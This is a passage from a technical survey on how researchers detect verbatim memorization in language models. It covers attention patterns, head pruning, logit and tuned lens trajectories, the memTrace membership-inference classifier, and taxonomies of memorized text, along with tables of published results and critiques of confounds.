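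Repetition inside the prompt also causes sharp attention, since a head that copies text must attend to the earlier occurrence. In their experiments with planted text, Huang and colleagues excluded every prompt that contained the first eight tokens of the continuation. Anyone testing an attention-based detector could do the same. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* used a broader filter that rejected samples with repeated substrings, more than five digits, many capital letters or certain characters typical of code.

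Even the direction of the effect varies. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) compared models fine-tuned for different tasks. Attention was more even in models for summarization and dialogue, which memorized a lot of their fine-tuning data, and more concentrated in models for sentiment classification, which memorized little. The paper compared tasks rather than memorized and new passages, and summarization may simply require attention to more of the input. Still, the result shows that concentrated attention isn't a general sign of memorization.

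### Attention to text that models can recite

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro studied recitation more directly, comparing sequences that Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) can recite with sequences from the same training data that the models fail to continue exactly. They measured the entropy of each head's attention and counted *saturated* rows, in which one position gets more than 95% of the weight.

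| Measure | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, recitable text | 2.08 | 1.27 |
| Average entropy, other text | 2.21 | 1.30 |
| Saturated rows, recitable relative to other text | 1.40 times | 1.76 times |

The entropy differs in the expected direction, but only by about 6% in Pythia and 2% in GPT-2 XL. Entropy averaged over all heads is therefore a weak signal, although a few heads may show large differences. Saturation distinguishes the groups better, which makes sense if recitation depends on occasional sharp peaks. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found that saturated heads were more likely to attend to the same position when the text was recitable.

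That agreement could arise because the heads are retrieving the same next word, or because of the attention sink, since these measures count the first token like any other position. If more heads are dormant on easily predicted text, both saturation and agreement would rise without any retrieval. Repeating the counts without the first token would help distinguish these explanations.

Saturated rows may also reflect predictability rather than memorization. On recitable text, the score of the model's top choice exceeded that of its second choice by 8.79 in Pythia and 7.68 in GPT-2 XL, compared with about 2 on the other text. The two kinds of text differ far more in the model's confidence than in its attention. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they had no controls matched for predictability. Text that is predictable but not memorized, such as an invented story that counts herons,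 might produce just as many saturated rows.

### Removing attention heads

Differences in attention would be more convincing as a signature if attention also helped to cause recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also tested this, by removing heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary text. They attached a gate to each head, kept all the other parameters fixed, and trained the gates to minimise

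max(0, L_gated − L_original − log r) + λ Σ σ(α)

L is the loss on ordinary text, and σ(α) is close to 1 for a head that stays and close to 0 for one that goes. With r set to 1, the first term penalises any increase in loss, while the second rewards removing heads. The researchers then compared the result with removing the same number of heads at random. With gates trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they obtained the following counts of 32-token suffixes:

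| Model | Heads removed | Recited by full model | Recited after pruning | Recited after random pruning | Perplexity: full, pruned, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08, 9.16, 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56, 7.32, 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90, 6.73, 17.20 |

Selective pruning removed 83 to 91% of the recitation and slightly improved perplexity. The improvement calls for some caution because perplexity was measured on a different part of the benchmark that guided the pruning. Random pruning reduced recitation by a similar amount but badly damaged the models.

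Training the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, removed a smaller and different set of heads and reduced recitation less. With 249 heads removed, Pythia 2.8B still recited 6,995 sequences, compared with 7,326 after random pruning. The choice of heads to remove therefore matters a great deal for ordinary text but not much for recitation.

These results don't show that the removed heads store memorized text. A single wrong token ends an exact recitation. If each token independently had a 94% chance of surviving the pruning, only about 14% of 32-token suffixes would survive whole, which is roughly the share that remained in Pythia 2.8B. Almost any mild disturbance could cause a drop this large. A more specific test would remove heads that saturate on recitable text and compare the effect with that of removing other heads equally important for ordinary text.

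The pruned GPT-2 XL no longer recited most of the sequences. The difference in average attention entropy reversed, and entropy was now 0.10 higher on those sequences than on the other text. The difference in saturation partly remained, with saturated rows still 1.32 times as common on those sequences. A detector based on either measure would need to be recalibrated after pruning.

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, replaced the attention maps of one whole layer at a time so that each token attended only to itself. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers, this sharply reduced recitation with little effect on benchmark scores. In early layers, it stopped the model from producing coherent text. Later layers also mattered in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, but the larger models were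 more resistant to the intervention.

An attention row with all its weight on one position has zero entropy, so in this experiment maximally concentrated attention suppressed recitation. Recitation requires information from the right earlier tokens, and entropy does not measure which tokens receive the weight.

Recitation can depend on a single attention head in a smaller model. *Don't Forget!* reports that setting the parameters of one first-layer head in Pythia 1B to zero left only 6 of 64 memorized sequences extractable. Loss on other text rose by about 0.25, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 22%, so the head also helps predict text that isn't memorized. The same search found no such head in the Pythia models with 1.4 billion or more parameters, so monitoring one head is unlikely to be enough in a larger model.

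### Memorizing with frozen heads

Removing an attention head tests whether recitation depends on it, but not whether the head's weights had to change for the model to memorize the passage. To test that, Huang and colleagues (2024) continued training Pythia 160M on text containing new planted sequences. In one version, they froze the attention heads and trained only the MLP layers.

When a planted sequence appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention heads memorized about 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when all its weights could change. When a sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training either the MLP layers or the attention heads alone was not enough. The researchers conclude that memorization requires learning in the MLP layers, but that a model can largely reuse its general attention mechanisms if a sequence occurs often enough.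 The evidence comes from one small model, whose MLP layers contain twice as many weights as its attention heads.

For frequently repeated text, then, attention heads don't need to learn a special pattern for each passage. This weakens the hypothesis behind attention-based detection but doesn't refute it. Freezing a head fixes how it computes queries and keys, but its attention weights also depend on its inputs. In the first layer the inputs stay the same too, so the weights for a given text can't change. In later layers the retrained MLP layers alter the hidden states the heads receive, so attention could still become sharper on the planted text. Huang and colleagues measured only how many tokens the model memorized. Comparing attention maps on the same text before and after such training would show how much of the signature comes from memorization.

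## How predictions form from layer to layer

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a prediction draws on. Researchers can also see how the prediction forms by applying the model's output layer to the hidden state after every layer, not just the last. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the **logit lens**, in 2020. If predictions of recited words form differently from those of newly composed ones, for instance in fewer layers, the logit lens could help detect recitation.

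### The logit lens

For the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ, the logit lens computes

p_ℓ = softmax( W · Norm(h_ℓ) )

W is the output layer's matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and Norm is the model's final normalisation step. At the last layer, the result is the model's ordinary output. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state.

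In this made-up example for a 24-layer model, the memorized phrase "Permission is hereby" is followed by "granted", and the new phrase "The gardener painted the old" is followed by "fence".

| Layer | "granted": rank | "granted": probability | "fence": rank | "fence": probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 900 | under 0.001 | 1,400 | under 0.001 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.02 | 120 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.02 |
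| 24 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.15 |

"Granted" is the top choice by layer 18 and remains so. "Fence" becomes the top choice later and ends with a low probability, because "shed" or "gate" would fit too. The **prediction depth** is the number of layers after which the top choice stops changing.

The lens has limits even when it works well. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, warn that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model needs later may never appear as a top token. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, also notes that a classifier may still be able to extract the correct answer from a layer where the lens doesn't show it.

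### Why early layers can mislead

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents the next token in the same way as the last layer does. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In OPT 125M and a small BLOOM model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last input token. On one passage, the lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. The lens couldn't decode those earlier layers, so its output could be mistaken for evidence that GPT-Neo forms its predictions very late.

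The lens also systematically favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages with those of the final output. The difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, but only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. A token's probability can therefore rise from layer to layer partly because this bias disappears.

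Their remedy, the **tuned lens**, first translates the hidden state into the form that the output layer expects:

p_ℓ = softmax( W · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) )

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ. Training adjusts them to make the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. In all the models tested, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and with less bias.

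The two lenses can give opposite results for the same layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied both to Pythia 6.9B. With the tuned lens, the top prediction in the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, while with the logit lens it was usually a rare token. They think the logit lens fails to decode the early layers, and a failed reading is likely to produce a rare token because most tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

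The tuned lens might instead have learned to favour common tokens. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens, giving "the" a thousand times less weight in training. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, so the preference for common words doesn't seem to come from how the lens was trained.

A tuned lens has a different weakness because it is meant to imitate the final output. Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide intermediate steps and make an early layer look closer to the final answer than it is. They also describe a newer Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state influences the model's later output, but its readings are noisy in early layers too. For detecting recitation, it is safest to compare two kinds of text using the same model and lens.

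### Idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), an early study of memorization, applied the logit lens to idioms that a model could complete only from memory. The last word of each idiom had to be the only correct continuation in any context, and predicting it had to require the whole phrase. "Play it by ear" qualifies because the meaning of "play" doesn't suggest "ear".

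The researchers collected idioms from four sources and dropped those with fewer than four words. They also removed an idiom if most of four language models could guess its ending from part of the phrase, as with "go back to the drawing board", or if its ending was too similar in meaning to an earlier word. This left 814 idioms. An idiom counted as memorized if the model predicted its ending correctly, which GPT-2 medium did for 364 idioms and GPT-2 large for 392. The researchers also tested two sizes of BERT, a model that fills in masked words.

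Haviv and colleagues then followed the predicted word through the layers and compared memorized idioms with idioms the model got wrong and with short fragments of Wikipedia. For memorized idioms, the prediction formed in two steps. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the correct ending climbed from an average rank of about 3,000 to near the top by layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. Its probability then rose steeply, and it ended above 0.6 in all four models. For the other texts, the two steps were much less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2. They concluded that early layers retrieve the memorized word and later layers add confidence.

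The starting ranks of memorized endings varied widely. In GPT-2 medium, their average starting rank was worse than that of the predictions for other texts, about 6,000 compared with 3,000. But 55% of them started at a good rank, so much of the climb in the average must come from the other 45%.

To test what the layers do, the researchers switched off parts of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 memorized idioms. An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons,

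MLP(h) = Σ m_j v_j

where m_j is the value of neuron *j* and v_j is the fixed vector it adds to the hidden state. In up to three neighbouring layers at a time, they set to zero either the ten neurons with the largest contributions or all the others. Switching off all the others in the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom. The effect shrank rapidly over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the same intervention rarely changed the predicted word but lowered its probability by up to 33%.

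These results support the idea that early layers determine the word and later layers raise its probability. They don't show that this pattern is specific to memorized text, because the researchers intervened only on memorized idioms. The first layer may matter for all text. When Belrose and colleagues removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only removing the first badly worsened its predictions on ordinary text.

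Confidence is another problem, since the memorized endings finished with about three times the probability of the other predictions. Haviv and colleagues trained classifiers to tell memorized idioms from the rest, using different information about the predicted word:

| Input to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
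| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |

The climb in rank is the more unusual of the two steps in the pattern, but it was a poor way to recognise memorized idioms, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The final probability alone worked nearly as well as the full trajectory in GPT-2 large, and somewhat less well in the other models.

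The pattern also appeared for 786 factual statements that GPT-2 medium completed correctly, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", so it doesn't distinguish fixed wording from recalled facts. The average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers, which didn't happen with the idioms. Haviv and colleagues attribute the drop to the many other ways such statements can continue. In 82 of 100 cases they checked, the model's top five predictions included more than one correct continuation.

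More recent work casts doubt on the second step as a sign of memorization. Chen, Han and Miyao applied the logit lens to memorized and unmemorized sequences in models from several families. In both groups, the probability of the token rose slowly at first and then jumped in the later layers, so they regard the jump as a general part of producing output. But memorized tokens had a higher probability in those layers, often by more than 0.5, and became predictable well before the final layer.

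### Early guesses and later refinement

Gupta and colleagues describe a process they call "guess-then-refine", which applies to all text. They used the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models continued passages from Wikipedia. The early layers have little information about the context, so they guess common words, which are the most likely to be right without it. Later layers replace most of these guesses. In Pythia 6.9B, they replaced about 80% of the first layer's guesses that were among the ten most common tokens, and nearly all of its rare ones.

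The layer at which the final word first became the top prediction depended heavily on the type of word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" reached the top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took closer to 20 layers. Kongmanee gives an example from GPT-2 that doesn't require a memorized passage. After "Hinton is a prominent figure", the model predicted "in" from an early layer onward and gave it a final probability of almost 100%.

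The layer at which a token becomes the top prediction also depends on its position within a phrase. Gupta and colleagues asked the models for facts with answers of one to three tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty. In correct three-token answers from Pythia 6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. As a check, they stopped the model at intermediate layers and found that its top prediction matched the final one much more often for the later tokens.

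Once a model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. The later tokens of wrong answers also needed fewer layers than the first, so a prediction can settle early even when the model hasn't recalled the right fact. If recitation works the same way, the first recited word needs the most layers and the following words need progressively fewer. A detector based on how many layers each prediction needs would then be least sensitive at the start of a recited passage, and would also respond to any well-known name.

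### Memorized or merely easy

Belrose and colleagues proposed prediction depth as a measure of difficulty, not of memorization. On eleven multiple-choice tasks, questions on which Pythia 12B's prediction settled in early layers tended to be learned early in training, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66.

When Pythia 12B reads the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, it becomes very confident in early layers after "It was the best of times", which has been taken as a sign of some memorization. But the novel continues "it was the worst of times", so several of the next words repeat the phrase just before them, and a model could copy them from the context.

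A fair test would compare tokens of the same kind and with the same final probability. It could compare "granted" in the MIT licence with the last "herons" in the invented counting story, and "the" in a recited passage with "the" in a new one. If the memorized words still settled at earlier layers, the layer at which a prediction settles would provide evidence of memorization that confidence alone doesn't. Haviv and colleagues didn't match their groups this way.

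*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a more distinctive trajectory than early settling in Qwen2.5-Math, whose training data seems to have included benchmark answers. Under the logit lens, a leaked answer appeared around layers 18 to 20, faded, then returned strongly at layer 23. Qwen3-8B showed the same peak and dip when it answered correctly, and a weaker first peak when it failed. In the controls, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the answer stayed negligible until the last few layers, whether it was right or wrong.

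A peak followed by a dip would be hard to explain only by the answers being easy to predict. But the lens works differently from one model to another, and the leaked answers and the controls come from different models. Comparing leaked and unleaked questions of equal difficulty in the same model would make a stronger comparison. The answers are also much shorter than a recited paragraph.

Other evidence suggests that the source of a prediction becomes visible only in the later layers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used the logit lens on questions where the prompt contradicted what the model had memorized. In every model family, the memorized answer and the one from the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. A word may be a leading candidate in an early layer before it is clear which of the two answers the model will give.

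Researchers have also not settled which layers matter most for recitation. Dentan and colleagues note that some studies trace verbatim memorization to early layers, whereas Menta and colleagues suppressed it in the last layers. Chen, Han and Miyao found that adding noise severely disturbed the hidden states in early layers and that later layers partly repaired the damage. They suspect that early layers prepare the memorized content and later layers turn it into output probabilities. If so, interrupting either stage could stop recitation, which may explain both results.

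### memTrace: a classifier for the whole trajectory

A detector can use the predictions from every layer instead of reducing them to a single depth. Belrose and colleagues ran outlier detectors on whole tuned-lens trajectories to spot prompts in which an attacker had inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer. The AUC was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a baseline that used only the hidden state of one middle layer scored 1.00 on the same five, so following the prediction through all the layers doesn't always improve detection.

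Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, combine trajectories with many other measurements in a method called memTrace. It is designed for membership inference, and it measures the following for each text:

- **Change between layers.** For each token, memTrace computes the distance between its hidden states in neighbouring layers, ‖h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ‖, and their cosine similarity.
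- **Confidence at each layer.** This group includes the probability of the top token, its lead over the second, and the entropy of the whole prediction. Dividing the average confidence by its standard deviation shows how steady it is across the text.
- **Smoothness across tokens.** After each new token, memTrace measures how far the average of all hidden states so far has moved.
- **Attention.** Besides attention entropy, the features include the share of attention on the previous token and the average distance to the tokens attended to.
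- **Activations and positions.** Other features count how many activations are close to zero, or compare the first token's hidden state with the last one's.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two hidden states, while distance also depends on their lengths. If a hidden state changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine is 1, because the vector has grown without changing direction. If it changes to (4, 3), the distance is 1.4 and the cosine is 0.96, because the vector has changed direction but not length.

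Summary statistics over the tokens, such as the mean and maximum, turn these measurements into a list of fixed length. For Pythia 1B, the list has 2,085 numbers: 705 for attention, 650 for confidence, 431 for changes between layers and 299 for the rest. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from labelled examples to tell members from non-members.

### How well memTrace works

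Makhija and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.85, but the 42 results in their main table, which cover seven models and six datasets, average about 0.825.

| Dataset | Perplexity, Pythia 1B | memTrace, Pythia 1B | memTrace, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (MIMIR) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.65–0.90 |
| PubMed Central (MIMIR) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Hacker News (MIMIR) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.71–0.85 |
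| GitHub (MIMIR) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| WikiMIA | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79–0.94 |
| BookMIA | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.91–0.99 |

On WikiMIA, where most members can be identified from the wording alone, a competing method reached 0.98 with Pythia 1B. The first three rows are more impressive because perplexity is no better than chance there. These scores aren't comparable with AttenMIA's, since perplexity did much better on GitHub in AttenMIA's tests.

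Differences in the text could still explain part of the result. Word counts alone separate the groups better than chance on MIMIR, and Makhija and colleagues report no such baseline. In their comparison, however, MIA-Tuner, which fine-tunes a model on labelled examples to recognise its own training data, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the same three datasets with Pythia 1B. It should have done better if the groups differed in some obvious way in their wording.

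The researchers also tested altered copies of the members, in which BERT had replaced about 15% of the words. With Pythia 1B, a classifier trained on the originals labelled only 14.6% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 12.9% of the altered PubMed Central texts as members. A classifier that relied on topic should have labelled many more as members. The signal seems to depend on exact wording, although the replacements may also have made the texts less predictable and lowered the model's confidence throughout.

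### Does familiar text take a shortcut?

Makhija and colleagues expected a model to process familiar text by a shorter route. If so, hidden states should change less between layers, neighbouring layers should be more similar, and later layers should stabilise sooner. This applies the idea of early settling to the whole hidden state.

Changes between layers ranked as the second most useful group of features on GitHub and the third on the other datasets, but the paper doesn't report whether the changes were smaller for members. The ranking doesn't show that they were, because a random forest, like AttenMIA's classifier, can use a difference in either direction. The ranking may also partly reflect the number of features, since the top three groups are the three largest.

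Where the paper reports a direction, the results are mixed. Some attention heads were more focused on members, as expected. But the entropy of the predictions varied more from token to token for members, although the researchers had expected steadier confidence on familiar text. They suggest that the model becomes extremely confident at a few "anchor" positions where it recognises the text.

Even if the changes turn out to be smaller, the model's confidence could be the reason. A single large activation, such as Slonski's certainty activation, can dominate the distance between two hidden states. The change at the layer where that activation first becomes large could therefore shrink on any predictable text, memorized or not. Repeating the measurement without such outliers, on members and non-members with equal loss, would give a clearer answer.

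When Makhija and colleagues used features from one layer at a time, the middle layers gave the highest AUC and the last layer did worse, which agrees with their view that the final output loses part of the signal. But their method, memTrace, detects membership, as AttenMIA does, so this result doesn't show that the middle layers are the best place to look for recitation. memTrace reached an AUC of 0.82 on Hacker News with Pythia-70M, a model so small that it probably can't recite more than a few of those posts.

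## Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Most of the detectors described so far use a single score for all memorized text. But a model may reproduce a passage because its training data contained thousands of copies, because the passage follows a simple pattern, or for reasons that are harder to explain. A detector can work well on one kind of memorized text and badly on another, and its average performance would hide the difference.

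### Sorting passages by copies and templates

Prashanth and colleagues sort passages from the Pile in four steps:

1. Check whether the passage is 32-extractable. If it isn't, it counts as not memorized.
2. Count how often its suffix occurs in the Pile. If there are more than five copies, the passage belongs to **Recite**.
3. Check whether the passage follows a repeating or incrementing template. If it does, it belongs to **Reconstruct**.
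4. Everything else belongs to **Recollect**.

The Recite category therefore covers only one kind of recitation. An example is a list from the Book of Revelation, "from the tribe of Simeon 12,000, from the tribe of Levi 12,000", which has seven copies. A list that begins "1970–71 Turkish Third Football League season" occurs once, and only the years change between entries, so it belongs to Reconstruct. The Gospel verse "Strive to enter through the narrow door" has four copies and follows no template, so it belongs to Recollect.

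To find templates, Prashanth and colleagues split a passage at its spaces and look for a cycle in which each item either stays the same or changes by a fixed amount. "Row 4 blue, row 5 blue, row 6 blue" counts as a template because only the number changes, and it always rises by one. The invented story about herons is just as easy to continue, but it wouldn't count because the days of the week change and the numbers are written as words. Predictable passages like this are classified as Recollect if they have few copies. The researchers acknowledge that recollected code consists largely of patterns their template rule doesn't cover.

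The threshold of five copies comes from comparing perplexity on memorized and unmemorized passages. The two groups differed most at six copies. Among heavily copied passages, they had nearly the same perplexity, so it barely indicated which ones the model had memorized. The model's internal processing need not change at the sixth copy, even though the list of tribes would have been classified as Recollect with two fewer copies.

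The three kinds grow at very different rates with model size:

| Kind | Memorized by Pythia 70M | Memorized by Pythia 12B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruct | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollect | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

The smallest model already completes templates more than half as often as the largest, while most recollection appears only in larger models. By these counts, 84% of what Pythia 12B memorized is Recite, 3% Reconstruct and 13% Recollect. The paper's printed percentages for this model are slightly different. They also show a sudden rise in reconstruction late in training, which disappears when the shares are calculated from the counts.

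Prashanth and colleagues then trained logistic regressions to predict which passages a model memorizes. Fitting a separate regression for each kind of memorization mostly worked better than fitting one for all, although the separate regressions had low precision on recollection. They relied on different features. More copies made memorization more likely for passages with few copies, but hardly mattered once a passage had more than five. Rare tokens made recollection less likely.

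Text with an unusual prefix was more likely to be memorized, unless it followed a template. The researchers suggest that an unusual prefix often has only one continuation in the training data, so it identifies the passage. Text that follows a template doesn't need an unusual prefix, because its prefix already contains the pattern.

### Classifying attention maps

Dentan and colleagues test whether these kinds of text also differ inside the model by feeding its attention maps to an image classifier. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. This suits attention maps because a repeated phrase appears as a diagonal line, and extra words before the phrase move the line without changing its shape.

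The researchers combined the heads of each layer by taking the largest or the average weight at each position, which left one 64 × 64 map per layer. They trained small networks on 4,000 passages of each kind and tested them on another 2,000 of each. They repeated this with eight network designs and three Pythia models (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters), and scored each network at three stages of training, which gave 144,000 test predictions per kind. They kept the training short to favour differences that are easy to learn.

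They scored each class with

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the network's labels for that class that are correct, and R is the share of the class's passages that it finds. A taxonomy's overall score is the lowest F1 of any class, so it can't do well if the networks fail on one kind. With the taxonomy of Prashanth and colleagues, the weakest class was Recollect. The networks found 66.7% of its passages, and 62.7% of the Recollect labels were correct, which gives an F1 of 64.7%.

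Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of sorting the same material. The best one has only two kinds of memorized text, **Guess** and **Recall**. A memorized passage is Guess if it follows a repeating or incrementing template, or if the overlap between its prefix and suffix scores at least 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3. All other memorized passages are Recall. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-3 counts the runs of three words that the texts share.

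For example, a passage might have the prefix "from the tribe of Levi twelve thousand" and the suffix "from the tribe of Issachar twelve thousand". Six of the seven words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.86. Only two of the five three-word runs match, so ROUGE-3 is 0.4. The ROUGE-L score is enough to classify the passage as Guess.

A random classifier has an F1 of 25% with four classes and 33.3% with three. To allow for this, Dentan and colleagues rescale the scores so that guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100%:

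adjusted F1 = (F1 − F1 of guessing) / (1 − F1 of guessing)

| How memorized text is divided | Classes, including text not memorized | Lowest F1 | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect | 4 | 64.7% | 53% |
| At most 50 copies, code, the rest | 4 | 72.8% | 64% |
| More than five copies, the rest | 3 | 80.8% | 71% |
| Template, the rest | 3 | 87.7% | 82% |
| Guess, Recall | 3 | 89.0% | 84% |

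The adjustment corrects for guessing but not for the other advantage of having fewer classes, which is that the networks can't confuse two kinds once the taxonomy merges them. The ROUGE rule also adds little. The original template test alone gives 87.7%, and its average F1 over the classes is 90.7%, slightly higher than the 89.9% with Guess and Recall. The table is good evidence that passages with strong internal repetition produce different attention maps, but much weaker evidence that the ROUGE rule sets the boundary in the right place.

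### Different layers for Guess and Recall

Dentan and colleagues traced each correct classification back to its input and kept the positions that favoured the right class over the others, to find which parts of the maps the networks relied on. In Pythia 12B, Guess depended most on the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6, and the important positions there formed diagonal lines in the prefix, the usual mark of repetition. Recall depended most on the final layers, where the important positions lay just below the main diagonal, where a token attends to the few tokens before it. Text that the model hadn't memorized depended more on the middle layers.

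The researchers link the Recall pattern to earlier evidence that a prefix encodes only some of the tokens in a memorized passage, while the model fills in the others from their neighbours. The difference between the kinds of memorization could also explain why some studies trace recitation to early layers and others suppress it in late ones. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples behind one influential result about a low-layer attention head were code snippets. If such samples are mostly Guess, the result may not hold for prose.

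This method shows which regions help a classifier, but it doesn't show whether the model needs those regions to recite. Attention maps of repetitive text contain diagonal lines whether or not the model can complete the text exactly. Switching off the early and late layers separately for Guess and Recall passages would be a more direct test, and Dentan and colleagues suggest it as future work.

### Is there a separate pattern for rarely seen text?

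Dentan and colleagues conclude that Recollect is not a distinct form of memorization, and that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion. Their networks labelled 18% of Recollect passages as Reconstruct and 9% as Recite. One passage, which has five copies, lists file paths that differ by only a word or two. It counts as Recollect under Prashanth and colleagues' rules, but its attention maps look like those of a template.

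The classification errors support a narrower conclusion, that small networks with little training couldn't reliably separate this class. Combining the heads of each layer discards information about which head attends to what, and the attention maps contain nothing from the MLP layers. The networks also reached an F1 of 64.7% for Recollect, compared with 25% for random guessing. A larger classifier, or one that also used hidden states, might separate the class better.

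Some of the researchers' other results suggest that the number of copies matters. When they divided memorized text only by whether a passage had more than five copies, the lowest F1 was 80.8%, and 80.4% in a second run. Templates make up about 18% of the passages with few copies in Pythia 12B, so they can explain only part of this result. The best four-class division also used a copy threshold. But passages with few copies may be different kinds of text, and the networks could be responding to that rather than to a different way of retrieving the passages.

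Dentan and colleagues also write that attention does not differ meaningfully between a random planted string and a software licence with 1,000 copies. Their benchmark used natural text from the Pile and no planted strings, so it did not test this comparison.

How one counts exposures matters more than attention maps for deciding whether models can memorize a passage after seeing it only a few times. Huang and colleagues inspected the recited text that seemed rarest and found that most of it consisted of templates or variants of other passages, which supports doubts that models memorize after so few exposures. Prashanth and colleagues tested a related explanation, that a rare sequence of tokens may be a common string that the tokenizer has split differently. If so, passages with many close textual matches should have been memorized more often, but the correlation among recollection candidates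 was neutral or negative.

They suspect that the model instead learns the slight differences between versions, such as Bible translations. The two accounts are compatible, because hundreds of similar verses could teach a model most of the wording, leaving it only a few words to learn from four exact copies.

### Error rates by kind

There appears to be no published probe on hidden states with separate scores for these kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give only overall AUCs for each model. The closest substitute is the full set of predictions from Dentan and colleagues' networks. Counting any label other than "not memorized" as an alarm gives these rates:

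| Text | Flagged as memorized |
|---|---|
| Recite | 98.1% |
| Reconstruct | 99.9% |
| Recollect | 93.8% |
| Not memorized, same networks | 15.8% |
| Guess | 97.6% |
| Recall | 95.7% |
| Not memorized, same networks | 10.2% |

The networks flagged almost all memorized text, but also too much text that wasn't memorized. If one passage in a hundred were memorized, more than nine in ten flagged passages would be false alarms, even at the 10.2% false-positive rate. The networks raised so many false alarms partly because two-thirds or three-quarters of the passages they were trained on were memorized. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but catch fewer memorized passages.

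The reliability of a detection depends heavily on its label. The networks gave the Reconstruct label to 90% of true templates and to 1% of text that the model hadn't memorized. The corresponding figures were 77% and 2% for Recite, and 67% and 13% for Recollect, so most false alarms had the Recollect label. Recollected text, which has the fewest copies and which Prashanth and colleagues consider most relevant to privacy, is therefore the hardest to distinguish from text that the model can't recite.

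Even the good results may not require detecting a trace of memorization. Dentan and colleagues define Guess entirely by the text, so a program that only compares prefix and suffix could identify these passages without running the model. They report no such baseline. Random text from the Pile rarely repeats itself as much, so a network could flag Guess passages just by recognising repetition. Unmemorized passages with the same amount of repetition would make better controls.

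For other detectors, we have to infer the likely strengths from their training examples. Slonski's probe was trained on text without code, and its labels came from a neuron chosen partly because it did not respond to repetition and predictable patterns. The probe should therefore do best on Recite, although it also flags some web templates. Rupa and Andy's small collections consist mainly of licences and similar boilerplate, so their probes should also do best on Recite. Their larger set comes almost entirely from GitHub and may contain many Guess passages.

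Measures of concentrated attention probably favour Guess, since copying also sharpens attention. Templates could therefore account for part of the difference that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found. Predictions should settle early in both heavily copied text and templates, since both are easy to continue.

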